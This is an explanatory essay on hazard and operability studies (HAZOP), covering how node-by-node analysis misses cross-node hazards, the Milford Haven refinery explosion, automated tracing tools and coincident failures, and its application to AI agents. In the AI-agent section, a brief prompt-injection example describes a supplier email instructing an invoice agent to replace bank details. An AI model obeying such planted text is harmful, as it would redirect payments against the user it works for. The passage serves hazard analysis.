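# Hazards between nodes: what HAZOP misses when it examines a system part by part, in process plants and in AI agents

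## How a HAZOP divides a system into nodes

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of engineers and operators goes through a system's design part by part and asks how each part could depart from what its designers intended. The method began at Imperial Chemical Industries, a British chemical company, where in 1963 three people met three days a week for four months to study the design of a phenol plant. They first asked what alternatives the designers had, and later asked what deviations could occur instead. HAZOP is now the most common method of hazard analysis in the process industries, and people also use it for railways, medical devices, software and office procedures.

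A HAZOP team divides the system into sections, called nodes, and examines them one at a time. This makes a large plant manageable, but the team can miss cross-node hazards, which have causes or conditions in two or more nodes, because no single node's record shows them in full. Such hazards have contributed to accidents in process plants. They also matter for AI agents, which are language models that pursue tasks by calling software tools. An agent's parts affect one another through ordinary text, so an analyst who examines them one at a time can miss even more of these hazards.

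### The procedure

The international standard for HAZOP is IEC 61882, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001) reproduces the first edition word for word as a British standard. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) replaced the first edition. The standard's word for a node is "part", which BSI defines as the "section of the system which is the subject of immediate study". A node can be physical, such as a pipe run or a vessel, or logical, such as one step in an operating procedure.

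The study leader usually lists the nodes before the first meeting. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, describes the usual order for a chemical plant. The leader starts at the first major vessel, marks each main inlet line as a node, then the vessel, then each main outlet line, and moves on to the next vessel. The leader adds side streams wherever it makes sense. Some companies merge lines and vessels into "super nodes" to save time. This gives a broader view of the process, but it complicates the discussion and can cause the team to miss scenarios.

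The team then agrees on the design intent of each node, which is what the designers want the node to do, including the permitted ranges of parameters such as flow, pressure, temperature and composition. (The 2001 edition divides parameters into "elements" and "characteristics", and the 2016 edition renames the elements "properties".) Primatech says many teams skip agreeing on the intent and tick parameters off a checklist instead, so they miss scenarios that depend on subtler aspects of the intent.

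Next come the guidewords. A guideword is a short prompt that the team applies to a parameter to produce a deviation, meaning a departure from the design intent. "No" plus "flow" gives "no flow". BSI lists seven basic guidewords and interprets them both for process plants and for programmable electronics:

| Guideword | Meaning | In a process plant | In a data link |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO | Complete negation of the intent | No flow | No data or control signal |
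| MORE | Quantitative increase | Higher temperature | Data at too high a rate |
| LESS | Quantitative decrease | Lower temperature | Data at too low a rate |
| AS WELL AS | The intent plus something else | Impurities | An extra or spurious signal |
| PART OF | Only some of the intent | An incomplete transfer | Incomplete data |
| REVERSE | Logical opposite of the intent | Backward flow | Normally not relevant |
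| OTHER THAN | Complete substitution | The wrong material | Incorrect data |

Four more guidewords (EARLY, LATE, BEFORE and AFTER) deal with time and sequence.

When a deviation looks credible, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and which safeguards would detect it or protect against it. The team then agrees on any action and names the person responsible. Beginners often confuse these categories. In Primatech's example, applying the guide word OTHER THAN to the maintenance step "replace gasket" gives the deviation "incorrect gasket specification". A novice may offer "leak" instead, but a leak is a consequence of fitting the wrong gasket.

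The team repeats the questions for every guideword, every parameter and finally every node. It can apply all the guidewords to one parameter before moving to the next, or apply one guideword to all the parameters before moving to the next, and in principle the results should be the same. BSI recommends a team of at least four people and rarely more than seven, including a leader from outside the design team, a recorder, a designer and someone who will use the system.

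### One row for a feed line

BSI illustrates the method with a deliberately simple plant. Two pumps send materials A and B from their supply tanks into a reactor, where they combine to form a product C. A must always be in excess of B in the reactor, because otherwise the mixture can explode. The node is the line that carries A. One row of its worksheet reads, lightly condensed:

| Column | Entry |
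|---|---|
| Node | Line from supply tank A to the reactor, including pump A |
| Design intent | Transfer A continuously, at a greater rate than B |
| Guideword and parameter | NO + transfer |
| Deviation | No transfer of A takes place |
| Possible causes | Pump A stopped; line blocked |
| Consequence | Explosion |
| Safeguards | None shown |
| Comment | Situation not acceptable |
| Action | Measure the flow of A; add a low-flow alarm and a low-flow trip that stops pump B |
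| Responsible | JK |

If pump A stops while pump B keeps running, B builds up in the reactor until A is no longer in excess. The drawing shows nothing that would warn the operators or stop the process. So the team proposes an alarm and a trip (an automatic shutdown), and one member takes on the follow-up work.

This row works because the team looked beyond line A, the node it was examining. The explosion happens in the reactor, and the remedy acts on pump B, which is on a line the team will examine separately. The design intent also involves both lines, since it sets the flow of A relative to the flow of B. If the designers had specified a fixed rate for A instead, pump B could run too fast while A flowed exactly as specified, and the worksheet for line A would show no deviation. The team would find the hazard only when it studied line B, and only if someone remembered why the rate of B matters.

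The trip also creates a new link between the lines. A faulty flow reading on line A can now stop pump B, which is a new cause of "no flow" in line B. A team that had already finished line B would need to go back to it.

Other rows in the same worksheet also depend on neighbouring nodes. Under REVERSE, the cause is a reactor pressure higher than the pump's discharge pressure, and the consequence is contamination of the supply tank, so the node is only the path between the reactor and the tank. Under MORE, the team finds that a road tanker could overfill the supply tank. It notes that this would have come up in the study of the tank, and asks for a high-level alarm "if not previously identified". The team has no record at hand that anyone did identify the problem, and is relying on another part of the study.

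In BSI's railway example, the node is the signal that a train's automatic protection equipment receives from the track, and the deviation is "no signal detected". This is one of the most serious deviations possible for a system that brakes a speeding train. The worksheet lists transmitter failure as the cause, leaves the trackside equipment, a whole subsystem, to a separate study, and assigns someone to review that study's results. Without that review, both studies can look complete even though the hazard has been overlooked.

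### Why teams divide, and what they take for granted

The main reason to divide a system is that human attention is limited. A HAZOP depends on people imagining things that have not happened, which they do far better for one pipe than for a refinery. BSI warns that success depends on the team's alertness and concentration, and recommends short sessions with breaks between them. With seven guidewords and four elements (material, activity, source and destination), the feed line has 28 combinations to consider, and BSI's sample worksheet records entries for twelve. A team can get through a list of that size and know when it has finished.

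Examining nodes in combination would take much longer. Primatech allows about two hours for a simple node, two to four for a moderate one, and four to six or more for a complex one. At three hours per node, a plant with 40 nodes takes 120 hours. The same plant has 780 pairs of nodes, which would take 780 hours at just one hour per pair, and 9,880 groups of three, which is too many for any team to review in meetings. Most of these combinations would also reveal nothing of interest, so it is reasonable to skip them if the few that matter are found some other way.

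Node-by-node study works well when few effects cross a boundary between nodes, the team knows which ones do, and a particular person follows each one across. The feed line meets these conditions because it has one dangerous interaction, which the designers understood and wrote into the design intent.

The usual advice on node size may make hazards between nodes easier to miss. BSI suggests small parts for complex or high-hazard systems and larger parts for simple ones, and IEC (2016) kept that advice in substance. Small nodes allow closer scrutiny of each item, but they also create more boundaries in the systems whose parts are likely to interact most. The standard gives no rule for where to divide a system, except that the team should be able to define the intent of each part adequately. Primatech expects different divisions of the same plant to give equivalent results, but concedes that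 nobody has proved this empirically.

Safeguards add another dependence between nodes. BSI allows a team to list a safeguard from another part of the system. This is reasonable, since a relief valve on a vessel may well protect the line that feeds it. But the worksheet for the line then depends on the valve working and on nobody later changing the vessel without telling the people responsible for the line.

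When a HAZOP team records "by exception", it writes down only the hazards and problems it found and the follow-up actions. BSI accepts this as a minimum but points out that it does not document how thorough the study was. A later reader cannot tell whether the team traced an effect into the next node and found it harmless, or never traced it.

Practitioners know about the problem, and many add global nodes, which stand for the whole plant or for a plant-wide service such as electric power. Primatech recommends them partly because a scenario with several failures may have causes in more than one node.

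### The standard's own list of limitations

Clause 5.2 of the 2001 edition of IEC 61882, on combining HAZOP with other methods, describes HAZOP as examining deviations of a single element or characteristic. A team that wants to assess several deviations together may use fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Clause 5.3 of the same edition lists five limitations. The first is that HAZOP "considers system parts individually" and examines the effects of deviations on each. BSI adds that a serious hazard sometimes involves an interaction between several parts, and may then need more detailed study with event trees or fault trees. This is sound advice once somebody has noticed the interaction, but it gives less help with finding one. A fault tree starts with an accident, and an event tree works forwards from an initial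 event to its possible outcomes. A team that has not seen the interaction may have no reason to draw either.

No technique is guaranteed to find every hazard, so a study of a complex system should not depend entirely on HAZOP. BSI asks for HAZOP to be used alongside other suitable techniques, within a coordinated system of safety management.

In the third entry, BSI warns that many systems are highly interlinked, so a deviation in one place may have its cause somewhere else. A local fix can leave that cause in place, and the accident can still happen. BSI adds that many accidents have happened because small local modifications had unforeseen effects elsewhere. A team could overcome the problem by following the implications of each deviation from one part to the next, but "in practice this is frequently not done". BSI cites no survey or count for that remark, so it is best read as the judgement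 of the experienced practitioners who drafted the standard.

According to the remaining entries, a HAZOP's success depends greatly on the leader's ability and the team's knowledge, and the study considers only the parts that appear on the design representation, meaning the drawings or other model the team works from. If an activity or connection is missing from the drawing, it has no node, so the team has no occasion to apply a guideword to it.

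The 2016 edition rewrote some of these passages. According to Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017), IEC replaced the remark about what teams frequently fail to do with a requirement that teams follow causes and consequences across the system. IEC also warns that in a highly interlinked system this may not cover every eventuality, and a "more rigorous event analysis" might then be necessary. IEC softened the entry on drawings too, and now suggests extra, non-specific guidewords such as "access" and "maintenance", and a final "common sense check" against a checklist.

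The procedure has also changed. The team should now re-examine a finished part, if necessary, when another part changes, as the new trip on pump B would require. When the team completes a part, the leader invites it to consider any other attributes that matter to the system's operation, which "could involve" looking at the system as a whole. For proposed modifications, IEC tells teams to consider the implications for the whole system, not only for the part that changes. Primatech records no change to the opening statement that HAZOP considers parts individually.

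Primatech interprets the revisions as a sign of higher expectations and says they match best practice in the process industries. That may be right, but best practice describes what good teams do, while the deleted sentence described what teams commonly do. The comparison is not evidence that ordinary practice improved between 2001 and 2016. The new text also doesn't change how teams search for hazards. They still apply guidewords to one node at a time and look more widely afterwards, with much less structure to guide them.

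This kind of search misses hazards in three main ways. A deviation in one node can cause deviations in others, which the standard calls a knock-on effect. Deviations can also coincide, by chance or because they share a cause, as when a power cut stops a pump and silences the alarm that should have reported the stoppage. And parts can conflict while each works as designed. Guidewords help least with these conflicts because they generate departures from intent, and here no part departs from its intent. The system can therefore be unsafe even if every worksheet is correct. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from losses and examines control loops instead of nodes, is another way to look for such conflicts.

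### The parts of an AI agent

HAZOP can be applied to more than pipes and vessels. BSI counts data and software as "material" and recommends the method for systems that involve flows of data as well as materials or people. An analyst could therefore divide an AI agent into nodes, and the natural boundaries between them are easy to find.

The central part of an AI agent is the model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its context window, the text it can take in at one time, holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever material the agent has gathered. The agent acts through tools, which include web search, email, file storage, payment systems and programs that run code. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a set format. Ordinary software carries it out and puts the result into the context window for the model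 to read before its next step. An agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times in one task.

Many agents also have a memory, a store outside the model that keeps notes or documents between sessions. Some agents hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which report back in text. Each sub-agent has its own context window and often its own tools. Users supply requests, corrections and approvals. One agent may serve a single person or thousands, and its users may share files or a memory without ever interacting.

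An agent that handles invoices for a small company might read the mailbox, look up each supplier in its memory, ask a sub-agent to check the amounts and prepare payments for a manager to approve. Someone could write down the design intent of each part. But most of what passes between the parts is free text, which has no equivalent of a pressure range.

Prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in material it reads as an instruction, also happens in the context window. A supplier's email might contain an invoice and a sentence telling the agent to replace the bank details it has on file. The email tool works correctly if it delivers the message accurately, as does the memory if it saves what the agent sends it. But the instruction and the invoice reach the model as text in the same window, and nothing in that arrangement forces the model to distinguish commands from information. Developers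 train models to resist such text and add filters around them, with imperfect results.

A company that wants to deploy such an agent may have to show that it is safe enough. One way to do so is with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It typically breaks a main claim into narrower claims and supports each with tests, analyses or operating records. High-hazard industries have long used safety cases, and British law requires them for offshore oil and gas installations. The evidence often includes HAZOP worksheets, usually to support the claim that the developers have identified the hazards. If the worksheets cover each node but leave out what passes between nodes, they support only the narrower claim that the developers have identified the hazards of each node taken separately.

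## Knock-on effects that cross node boundaries

A pipe that leaves one node enters another, so a deviation at the outlet of the first is also a deviation at the inlet of the second. McCoy (1999), in *Combining Qualitative and Quantitative Reasoning to support Hazard Identification by Computer*, gives an example from the end of a chemical process. A product flows from a reactor to a tank, and on the way a valve adds a small dose of inhibitor, a chemical that stops the product from polymerising (joining into long molecules). A pump then moves the mixture from the tank to storage. If the inhibitor valve fails closed, the inhibitor concentration falls in the tank and then in the pump, and the product may polymerise in the pump or in storage. The level and pressure in the tank, which lies between the valve and the pump, may look normal throughout.

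Deviations also travel against the flow. If a vessel's outlet valve closes, the vessel fills, and eventually the pressure rises in the line that feeds it.

A control loop measures a variable and adjusts a valve to hold it steady, which usually moves the disturbance somewhere else. If the feed to a tank surges, a level controller lets more liquid out, so the level stays steady and the surge passes to the next node. With a flow controller on the outlet instead, the tank would fill while the flow to the next node would not change. A loop can also turn a deviation into its opposite. If a level sensor wrongly reads high, the controller drains the tank, so a false reading of "more level" causes "less level" in the tank.

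Operators are part of these loops too. They act on what the displays show, often in a node some distance from the original fault, and their corrections create new disturbances downstream. A wrong statement in one AI agent's report can similarly spread when another agent acts on it. A failure in a shared service such as electric power works differently because it disturbs many nodes at once.

### Where the worksheet loses the trail

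Many HAZOP teams look for causes only inside the node they are examining but follow consequences wherever they lead. This is sensible because they record each chain only once, in the row where it starts. For example, the team that examines the inhibitor line records the failed valve and follows its effects to the pump, so nobody has to list the valve again under the tank, the pump and the storage.

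The arrangement fails if the team also stops tracing consequences at the edge of the node. The inhibitor row then ends at "low inhibitor in the product", and the team studying the pump looks only for causes inside it and never asks why the inhibitor might be missing. Neither row records the hazard, although both are accurate. This omission is more likely when separate teams study adjoining units, perhaps months apart, because the first team may not know what low inhibitor would do and the second may assume the first has dealt with it.

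*HAZOPExpert*, by Vaidhyanathan, Venkatasubramanian and Dyke, compares a team's HAZOP of a refinery unit with the output of a computer program. The unit cleans "sour" water, which contains ammonia and hydrogen sulphide. A drum separates oil from the water, a tank holds the water, and a stripper then removes the toxic gases with steam. For a low boundary between oil and water in the drum, the team wrote that oil would overflow into the water leaving the drum. The program traced the oil through the downstream equipment to the stripper, which the oil would gum up. Vaidhyanathan and colleagues comment that a team will find it difficult to trace consequences through all the downstream units. They built the program, so they had a reason to stress its advantages, but the paper includes both sets of results for readers to compare.

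People also take shortcuts when they do follow a chain. Wakeman, Chung and colleagues suggest in *Computer Aided Hazard Identification* that after working through a chain once, a person remembers its two ends and then treats them as directly connected. This saves effort and does no harm unless someone later changes a link in the middle.

### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994 an explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales injured 26 people. It happened about five hours after the first disturbance, and the fuel escaped from a different piece of equipment than the one with the original fault. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated and published a full report in 1997. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* summarises the case.

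The accident involved the cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, and the vapour recovery section, which separates those products. The wet gas compressor feeds gas into the recovery section, where a column called the deethaniser removes ethane and lighter gases. The remaining liquid flows to a second column, the debutaniser, which removes butane. What is left drains through an outlet valve that the investigators called valve B. If any of this equipment has to release material quickly, the material goes to a flare, a tall stack that burns it. On the way, the flare knock-out drum catches liquid so that only gas reaches the stack.

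In the morning an electrical storm disturbed several units, and lightning started a fire at the crude distillation unit, which supplied the others. The operators shut down everything except the cracking unit. The deethaniser lost its feed, the debutaniser then ran short, and valve B closed. When the feed came back, valve B should have opened again. The control system showed it as open, but it had stuck shut.

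Liquid therefore kept entering the debutaniser and could not drain out. Low flow in one vessel had led to a high level in the next. Once the debutaniser was full, it could empty only through its pressure relief valves to the flare, and it vented three times. Meanwhile, the compressor tripped twice, and the gas it would have taken also went to the flare. The flare drum filled with liquid.

The operators had little chance of working this out from their screens. None of the displays gave an overview of the process or a mass balance, which compares what enters a vessel with what leaves it. A mass balance would have shown liquid going into the debutaniser and none coming out, whatever the control system showed for valve B. Instead, from about 13:12, the operators faced 275 alarms in the 10.7 minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.3 seconds.

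At 13:23 the flare drum's outlet pipe, which was designed to carry gas, broke as gas pushed liquid through it. Marsh (2020), in *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture*, explains that the pipe broke at an elbow that corrosion had already weakened. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped, ignited some 110 metres away and exploded. The blast disabled the flare system, so the safest course was to let the fires burn, and they lasted until the Tuesday evening. The refinery stayed shut for nine weeks and took nine more to return to full capacity. Marsh puts the cost at $154 million.

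The drum might have coped three years earlier. It originally had an automatic system that pumped liquid to storage tanks at about 221 cubic metres an hour. In 1991, to lose less hydrocarbon and spend less on reprocessing it, the company changed this so that the drum automatically returned its liquid to the vapour recovery section, at only 7 to 9 cubic metres an hour. The old system could remove 100 cubic metres of liquid in 27 minutes, while the new one would need more than eleven hours. The change also sent the liquid back towards the equipment that was overflowing.

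The accident provides a well-documented chain of events on which to test HAZOP. It can't show that a HAZOP would have missed the problem, because HSE's investigators found no record that anyone had assessed the safety of the 1991 change.

### Three worksheets for one accident

The table below is a reconstruction, not an extract from the refinery's records or HSE's report. It shows what competent teams might reasonably have written about the plant as it stood after 1991, examining each node separately.

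| | Debutaniser | Wet gas compressor | Flare drum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | More level | No flow of gas | More level |
| Causes | Outlet valve closed or stuck | Compressor trips | Liquid arrives from relief valves; pump-out stops |
| Consequences | High pressure; release through relief valves | Gas backs up and goes to flare | Liquid enters the outlet pipe |
| Safeguards | Level control; relief valves to flare | Release to flare | High-level alarm; automatic pump-out |

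Each of these rows is correct. The first contains the initial fault, and the last contains the event that broke the pipe. But the first two rows count the flare as a safeguard, while the third treats the same releases as a cause of trouble. No row compares how fast liquid can reach the flare drum with how fast the drum can discharge it. A blocked debutaniser can send liquid to the flare for as long as its feed continues, and the drum can discharge only 7 to 9 cubic metres an hour. The feed rate is in the debutaniser's design data and the pump-out rate is in the drum's, so a team has no obvious reason to compare them unless somebody asks where the liquid goes next and how long it keeps coming.

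The compressor row adds gas to a drum that may already be full of liquid. That gas drove the liquid into the outlet pipe. A team examining the compressor would normally picture the drum empty, as it is on an ordinary day.

A good team could still have found the hazard from any of the three starting points. A team starting at the debutaniser would have had to continue past "relief valves to flare", which looks like a natural place to stop because the relief valves have worked and the vessel is safe.

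### Tracing deviations by computer

Following long chains is repetitive, and researchers have been trying to automate it since the 1970s. The usual tool is a signed directed graph, in which each point is a variable, such as the level in a vessel, and each arrow means that one variable influences another. (Graph theorists call the points "nodes", but they are much smaller than HAZOP nodes.) In *Computer-Aided Hazard Identification*, Larkin, Rushton and colleagues define a plus on an arrow from X to Y to mean that Y rises and falls with X, and a minus to mean that Y moves the opposite way.

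Four variables are enough to follow the debutaniser's part of the Milford Haven accident:

| Arrow | Sign | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of valve B → flow out of the debutaniser | + | A wider valve passes more liquid |
| Flow out → level in the debutaniser | − | More outflow leaves less behind |
| Level in the debutaniser → level in the flare drum | + | An overfull column spills through its relief valves |

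If valve B is too far closed, the outflow is low, because the first arrow is a plus. The second arrow is a minus, so low outflow gives a high level in the debutaniser. The third is a plus, so the flare drum's level is high too. Multiplying the signs gives the same answer in one step. Plus times minus times plus is minus, so the valve opening and the drum level move in opposite directions. A program can also search backwards from "high level in the flare drum", following the arrows in reverse until it reaches valve B.

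The level controller adds one more arrow, a plus from the level in the debutaniser back to the opening of valve B. This completes a loop with the signs plus, minus and plus. Their product is minus, so the loop opposes any disturbance. A rising level opens the valve, which brings the level down again. When valve B stuck, the level no longer affected its opening, but the control room had no indication of this.

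The example also shows how plain signs can give a false prediction. If valve B is too far open, the same arithmetic predicts a low level in the flare drum. But a debutaniser sends nothing to the flare whether its liquid level is normal or too low, so the drum is unaffected. Larkin and colleagues had the same problem with a column in which rising liquid could cover the gas inlet and choke the flow, but falling liquid would not normally increase it. They replaced the two signs with six codes, so that an arrow can apply to deviations in one direction only.

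The size of an effect is harder to capture than its direction, because each arrow carries only a plus or minus sign. Suppose an analyst adds the pump-out to the graph, with a minus arrow from the pump-out rate to the level in the drum. The arrow is the same whether the rate is 221 cubic metres an hour or 8, so the graph would miss the drop in capacity that let the drum overfill. It would show the other part of the 1991 change, since returning the liquid to the vapour recovery section creates a new arrow and a new loop.

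### What the early programs found

HAZOPExpert, the program that followed the oil to the stripper, dates from the mid-1990s. It checked 734 deviations in the sour water plant, covering every unit and pipe, in about an hour. The human team had grouped the equipment into 12 nodes and considered 135 deviations, recording 32 causes and 32 consequences. The program found all of those and many more, but much of the excess came from effects too weak to matter. The team could dismiss such effects because it knew the sizes, flows and normal conditions of the equipment, while the program had no such figures and took the worst case each time. This version also couldn't pass consequences upstream, so it could not handle the guideword REVERSE. The first step at Milford Haven also ran upstream, from a shut valve to the vessel behind it.

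A group at Loughborough University had similar trouble with a program called AutoHAZID. In 1997, Wakeman and colleagues ran it on the feed section of a chemical plant whose HAZOP was published in 1974. The published study gave about two causes for each consequence, and the program gave about ten. Many of the extra causes were near-duplicates. For example, the human study had one entry for a closed isolation valve, while the program listed every isolation valve on the line separately. The group made the report far shorter by adding filters that merged similar faults, removed repeats and dropped scenarios that were impossible with the plant's fluids. They thought that if only one scenario in twenty was new and interesting, reading the report would probably take more effort than it saved.

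A graph can also give the wrong answer, which is a more serious problem than the clutter. McCoy, who worked on the same program, describes a pump that sends liquid from a tank through a valve. Past the valve, a side line returns part of the flow to the tank. If the valve fails fully open, the tank's level should normally fall. But the graph contains two paths from the valve to the level. The path back through the pump correctly predicts a fall, while the path through the return line predicts a rise. AutoHAZID resolved such conflicts by choosing the shortest path. This usually worked, but here the wrong path was shorter, with five arrows instead of six.

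The developers fixed this with a special rule. McCoy was not happy with it but saw few alternatives, because the correct answer depends on a mass balance around the whole loop, which a model of the valve or the tank alone cannot contain. The operators at Milford Haven lacked the same kind of information. A program that links models of individual parts can follow a disturbance much further than a tired team can, but it may still need information about the whole system to predict which way the level will move.

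By 2017, automated HAZOP tools had not replaced the manual method, and opinion of them was still mixed. In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) judged that attempts to semi-automate HAZOP did not seem fully satisfactory. But *Automated HAZOP revisited*, which draws on its author's more than 30 years of applying such tools, reports that combining the tools with manual study significantly improved the quality of HAZOPs and saved a limited but useful amount of effort.

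### Recent work

The newest graph-based tools have the same strengths and many of the same weaknesses. In *Towards a Phenomena-based HAZOP*, Mocellin and Urbas (2026) tested theirs on the HAZOP standard's example of a reactor with two feed lines. They built the graph from mass and energy balances expressed in words and signs, without numbers. In under three minutes, the program found 1,275 distinct paths from a cause through a deviation to a consequence. Each path lists the variables it passes through, so a reviewer can check the reasoning link by link, which an ordinary worksheet rarely allows. But at one minute per path, the review would take 21 hours for one of the simplest plants anyone would study. Mocellin and Urbas acknowledge that experts must still filter the output, that the model leaves out safeguards, and that nothing yet ranks the paths by importance. They offer the tool as preparation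 for a HAZOP team early in a design.

Simulation can calculate the size of a knock-on effect. *Automated HAZOP from STID and Simulation*, from the Norwegian energy company Equinor, describes a workflow that starts with a numerical model of a process. The software copies the model, makes a piece of equipment fail in each copy, calculates what happens and drafts HAZOP rows from the results. This calculation could distinguish 221 cubic metres an hour from 8 if the model included the flare system and the run lasted long enough for the drum to fill. Equinor likewise presents the output as a first pass for a team with a human chair.

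Language models instead write the worksheet as text. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) compared the worksheets of four models with one prepared by experts. The cheapest model cost about one cent per worksheet, and the most productive wrote 34 scenarios in each. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' version, yet only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. The researchers finished this work in 2025, and current models would probably do better. The gap between the two scores still matters, because a worksheet can read much like an expert's and be mostly wrong.

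*OperAItor* (2026) presents a system that combines a language model with a graph to help operators recover from faults while a plant is running, the kind of help the Milford Haven control room needed. The graph has 680 points and 1,157 relations, covering equipment, alarms, known faults and automatic shutdowns. When something goes wrong, the software gives the language model only the relevant part of the graph, reaching one step in each direction, and the model proposes actions without carrying them out. This limit keeps the model's input manageable, but it could also cut off the far end of a chain like the one from valve B to the flare drum, which took three steps even in the simplified version above.

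### Does a competent team need any of this?

Many practitioners would say that the problem is poorly conducted HAZOPs rather than the method itself. The method has never told teams to stop at the edge of a node. An early British definition, which Wakeman and colleagues quote, already includes the effects of a malfunction "on the facility as a whole". McCoy goes further and says that HAZOP is particularly good at finding multi-step chains that arise from how the parts of a plant are connected. BSI's worksheet for the feed line supports this view, since the team traces the effects of a stopped pump as far as an explosion in the reactor.

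This is a fair defence of the method, and a team that knows its plant will follow many chains without software. How far it gets depends on the chain. In BSI's example, the explosion is one step away and the design intent mentions the danger. In the sour water case, several pieces of equipment lay between the drum and the stripper, and the team's entry stopped at the drum. There seems to be no good count of how often teams stop early, so it is unclear whether that entry was typical.

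Skill also helps less when the chain passes through an event that looks like the end of it. A relief valve that opens on time has protected its vessel, and few people would fault a team for stopping there. To follow the chain further, the team at the debutaniser would have needed to know the flare drum's current pump-out rate, and after 1991 someone would have had to tell them that the rate had changed.

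## Combinations of deviations and shared causes

A knock-on chain starts from one deviation, but some accidents need two that do not cause each other, such as a stopped pump in one node and a blocked drain in another. A team that follows every deviation to its last consequence can still miss these accidents, because each deviation may be harmless alone.

Teams don't search for such pairs because there are too many, far more than there are pairs of nodes. Suppose a plant has 60 nodes, each with 20 deviations worth discussing. That makes 1,200 deviations, which would take 200 hours to discuss at ten minutes each. The same deviations form 719,400 pairs (1,200 × 1,199 ÷ 2). Only 11,400 of these lie within a single node, so 708,000 pairs, or 98.4%, span two nodes. At ten minutes a pair, discussing the whole set would take about 120,000 hours, or about 60 years of full-time meetings.

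### The double jeopardy rule

By convention, HAZOP teams leave out scenarios that need two independent failures at once. This is called the double jeopardy rule. *Przeoczone zagrozenie* (2025), an article from Poland's technical inspection office (UDT), traces the idea to the sizing of relief valves. A 1997 guide from the American Petroleum Institute (API) let designers assume that two causes of overpressure would not coincide if they had no process, mechanical or electrical link.

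In 2014 the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, defined double jeopardy as two independent initiating events or other revealed failures occurring at the same time. Under API's standard of the same year, designers should normally treat a latent failure, one that nobody has noticed, as an existing condition. Strictly applied, the rule therefore covers only independent failures that somebody notices promptly.

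According to UDT, teams often apply it too hastily. For example, a team may count several valves left shut as several errors when the operator skipped a single step of the procedure that covers them all. Another mistake is to count a failed safeguard as the second failure. The Process Improvement Institute, a process-safety consultancy, points out that a deviation followed by the failure of a safeguard is an ordinary HAZOP scenario, which the team should always discuss.

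H2Tools, a hydrogen-safety website, describes a plant where a new safety coordinator found the team discarding any scenario that needed several failures. The team leader told her they had worked this way for years and that none of the many auditors and government inspectors had challenged it. This is one anonymous case, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

*Hazard identification* (2022), from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator NOPSEMA, warns that major accidents usually result from a combination of factors and that some operators had dismissed such combinations as not credible. That is a good reason to keep an open mind about combinations, but it doesn't help a team choose which of 708,000 pairs of deviations to examine. The pattern is also partly a result of good design, because where engineers have already guarded against single failures, combinations cause most of the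 remaining accidents.

### How often two deviations coincide

The rule assumes that coincidences are too rare to matter, and a short formula can test this. Let λ be how often a deviation occurs, in times per year, and τ how long it lasts, in years. Deviation 1 occurs λ1 times a year, and the chance that deviation 2 begins while it lasts is about λ2τ1. Coincidences that start with deviation 1 therefore happen λ1λ2τ1 times a year. Those that start with deviation 2 happen λ1λ2τ2 times a year. Adding the two gives the coincidence rate:

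λ1λ2(τ1 + τ2)

This holds if the deviations are independent and each is present only a small part of the time.

Suppose two independent deviations each occur 0.1 times a year, and operators correct each one within 8 hours. The two overlap at a rate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 16/8,760, or about 0.00002 times a year. That is once in 55,000 years, and few people would object if a team ignored it.

If one of the deviations instead stays hidden for six months, the rate rises to about 0.005 a year, or once in 200 years, which is more than 250 times as often. Six months is the average delay when a deviation gives no sign and technicians test the equipment once a year. Hidden failures are common in equipment that normally stands still. In UDT's example, a control valve sticks open, and nobody finds out until it has to close, perhaps months or years later. A known failure can have a similar effect if the repair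 takes weeks.

Duration is easy to leave out of the calculation. UDT considers two pressure regulators that each fail 0.1 times a year and take four hours to make safe. It calculates that their failures overlap 0.000009 times a year, which matches the formula. For comparison, it also multiplies 0.1 by 0.1 to get 0.01 a year, but that is roughly the chance that both regulators fail at some point in the same year, whether or not the failures overlap.

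Coincidences can be common in the plant as a whole even when each pair of deviations rarely coincides. If all 1,200 deviations in the invented plant occurred once in ten years and lasted 8 hours, the plant would have about 13 coincidences a year. Almost all would be harmless. But if one cross-node pair in 10,000 were dangerous, there would be about 71 dangerous pairs, and the deviations in one of those pairs would coincide about once in 770 years. That is a high frequency for a fatal explosion. Nigel Hyatt made the general point, in a 2003 guidebook that UDT quotes, that any particular double failure is extremely rare, but there are so many possible ones that some unforeseen double failure is fairly likely.

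Refusing to apply the rule to hidden failures is correct, but it leaves too many combinations to search. Even if only 40 of the 1,200 deviations could stay hidden, they would form 47,180 pairs with each other and with the rest, and examining them would take nearly 7,900 hours. The Process Improvement Institute's teams discuss only the double failures that someone in the room finds credible, partly because a person who raises one has probably seen it happen. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it misses combinations that nobody in the room already suspects.

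### Failures that share a cause

The formula also assumes independence, which is often wrong. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, quote a nuclear industry definition of a common-cause failure as one in which two or more components are in a failed state at once, or within a short time, as a direct result of a shared cause. The cause might be a power cut, a corrosive fluid, a design fault or a technician who makes the same mistake twice.

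Engineers usually estimate the frequency of such failures with the beta factor (β), the fraction of a component's failures that have a shared cause and also affect its counterpart. If a component fails λ times a year, (1 − β)λ of the failures are independent and βλ are shared. With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, both components fail together 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 times a year. This is the same rate as the failure that stayed hidden for six months, even though operators could notice and correct these failures within hours. Faster repairs barely change the rate, because both components fail at once.

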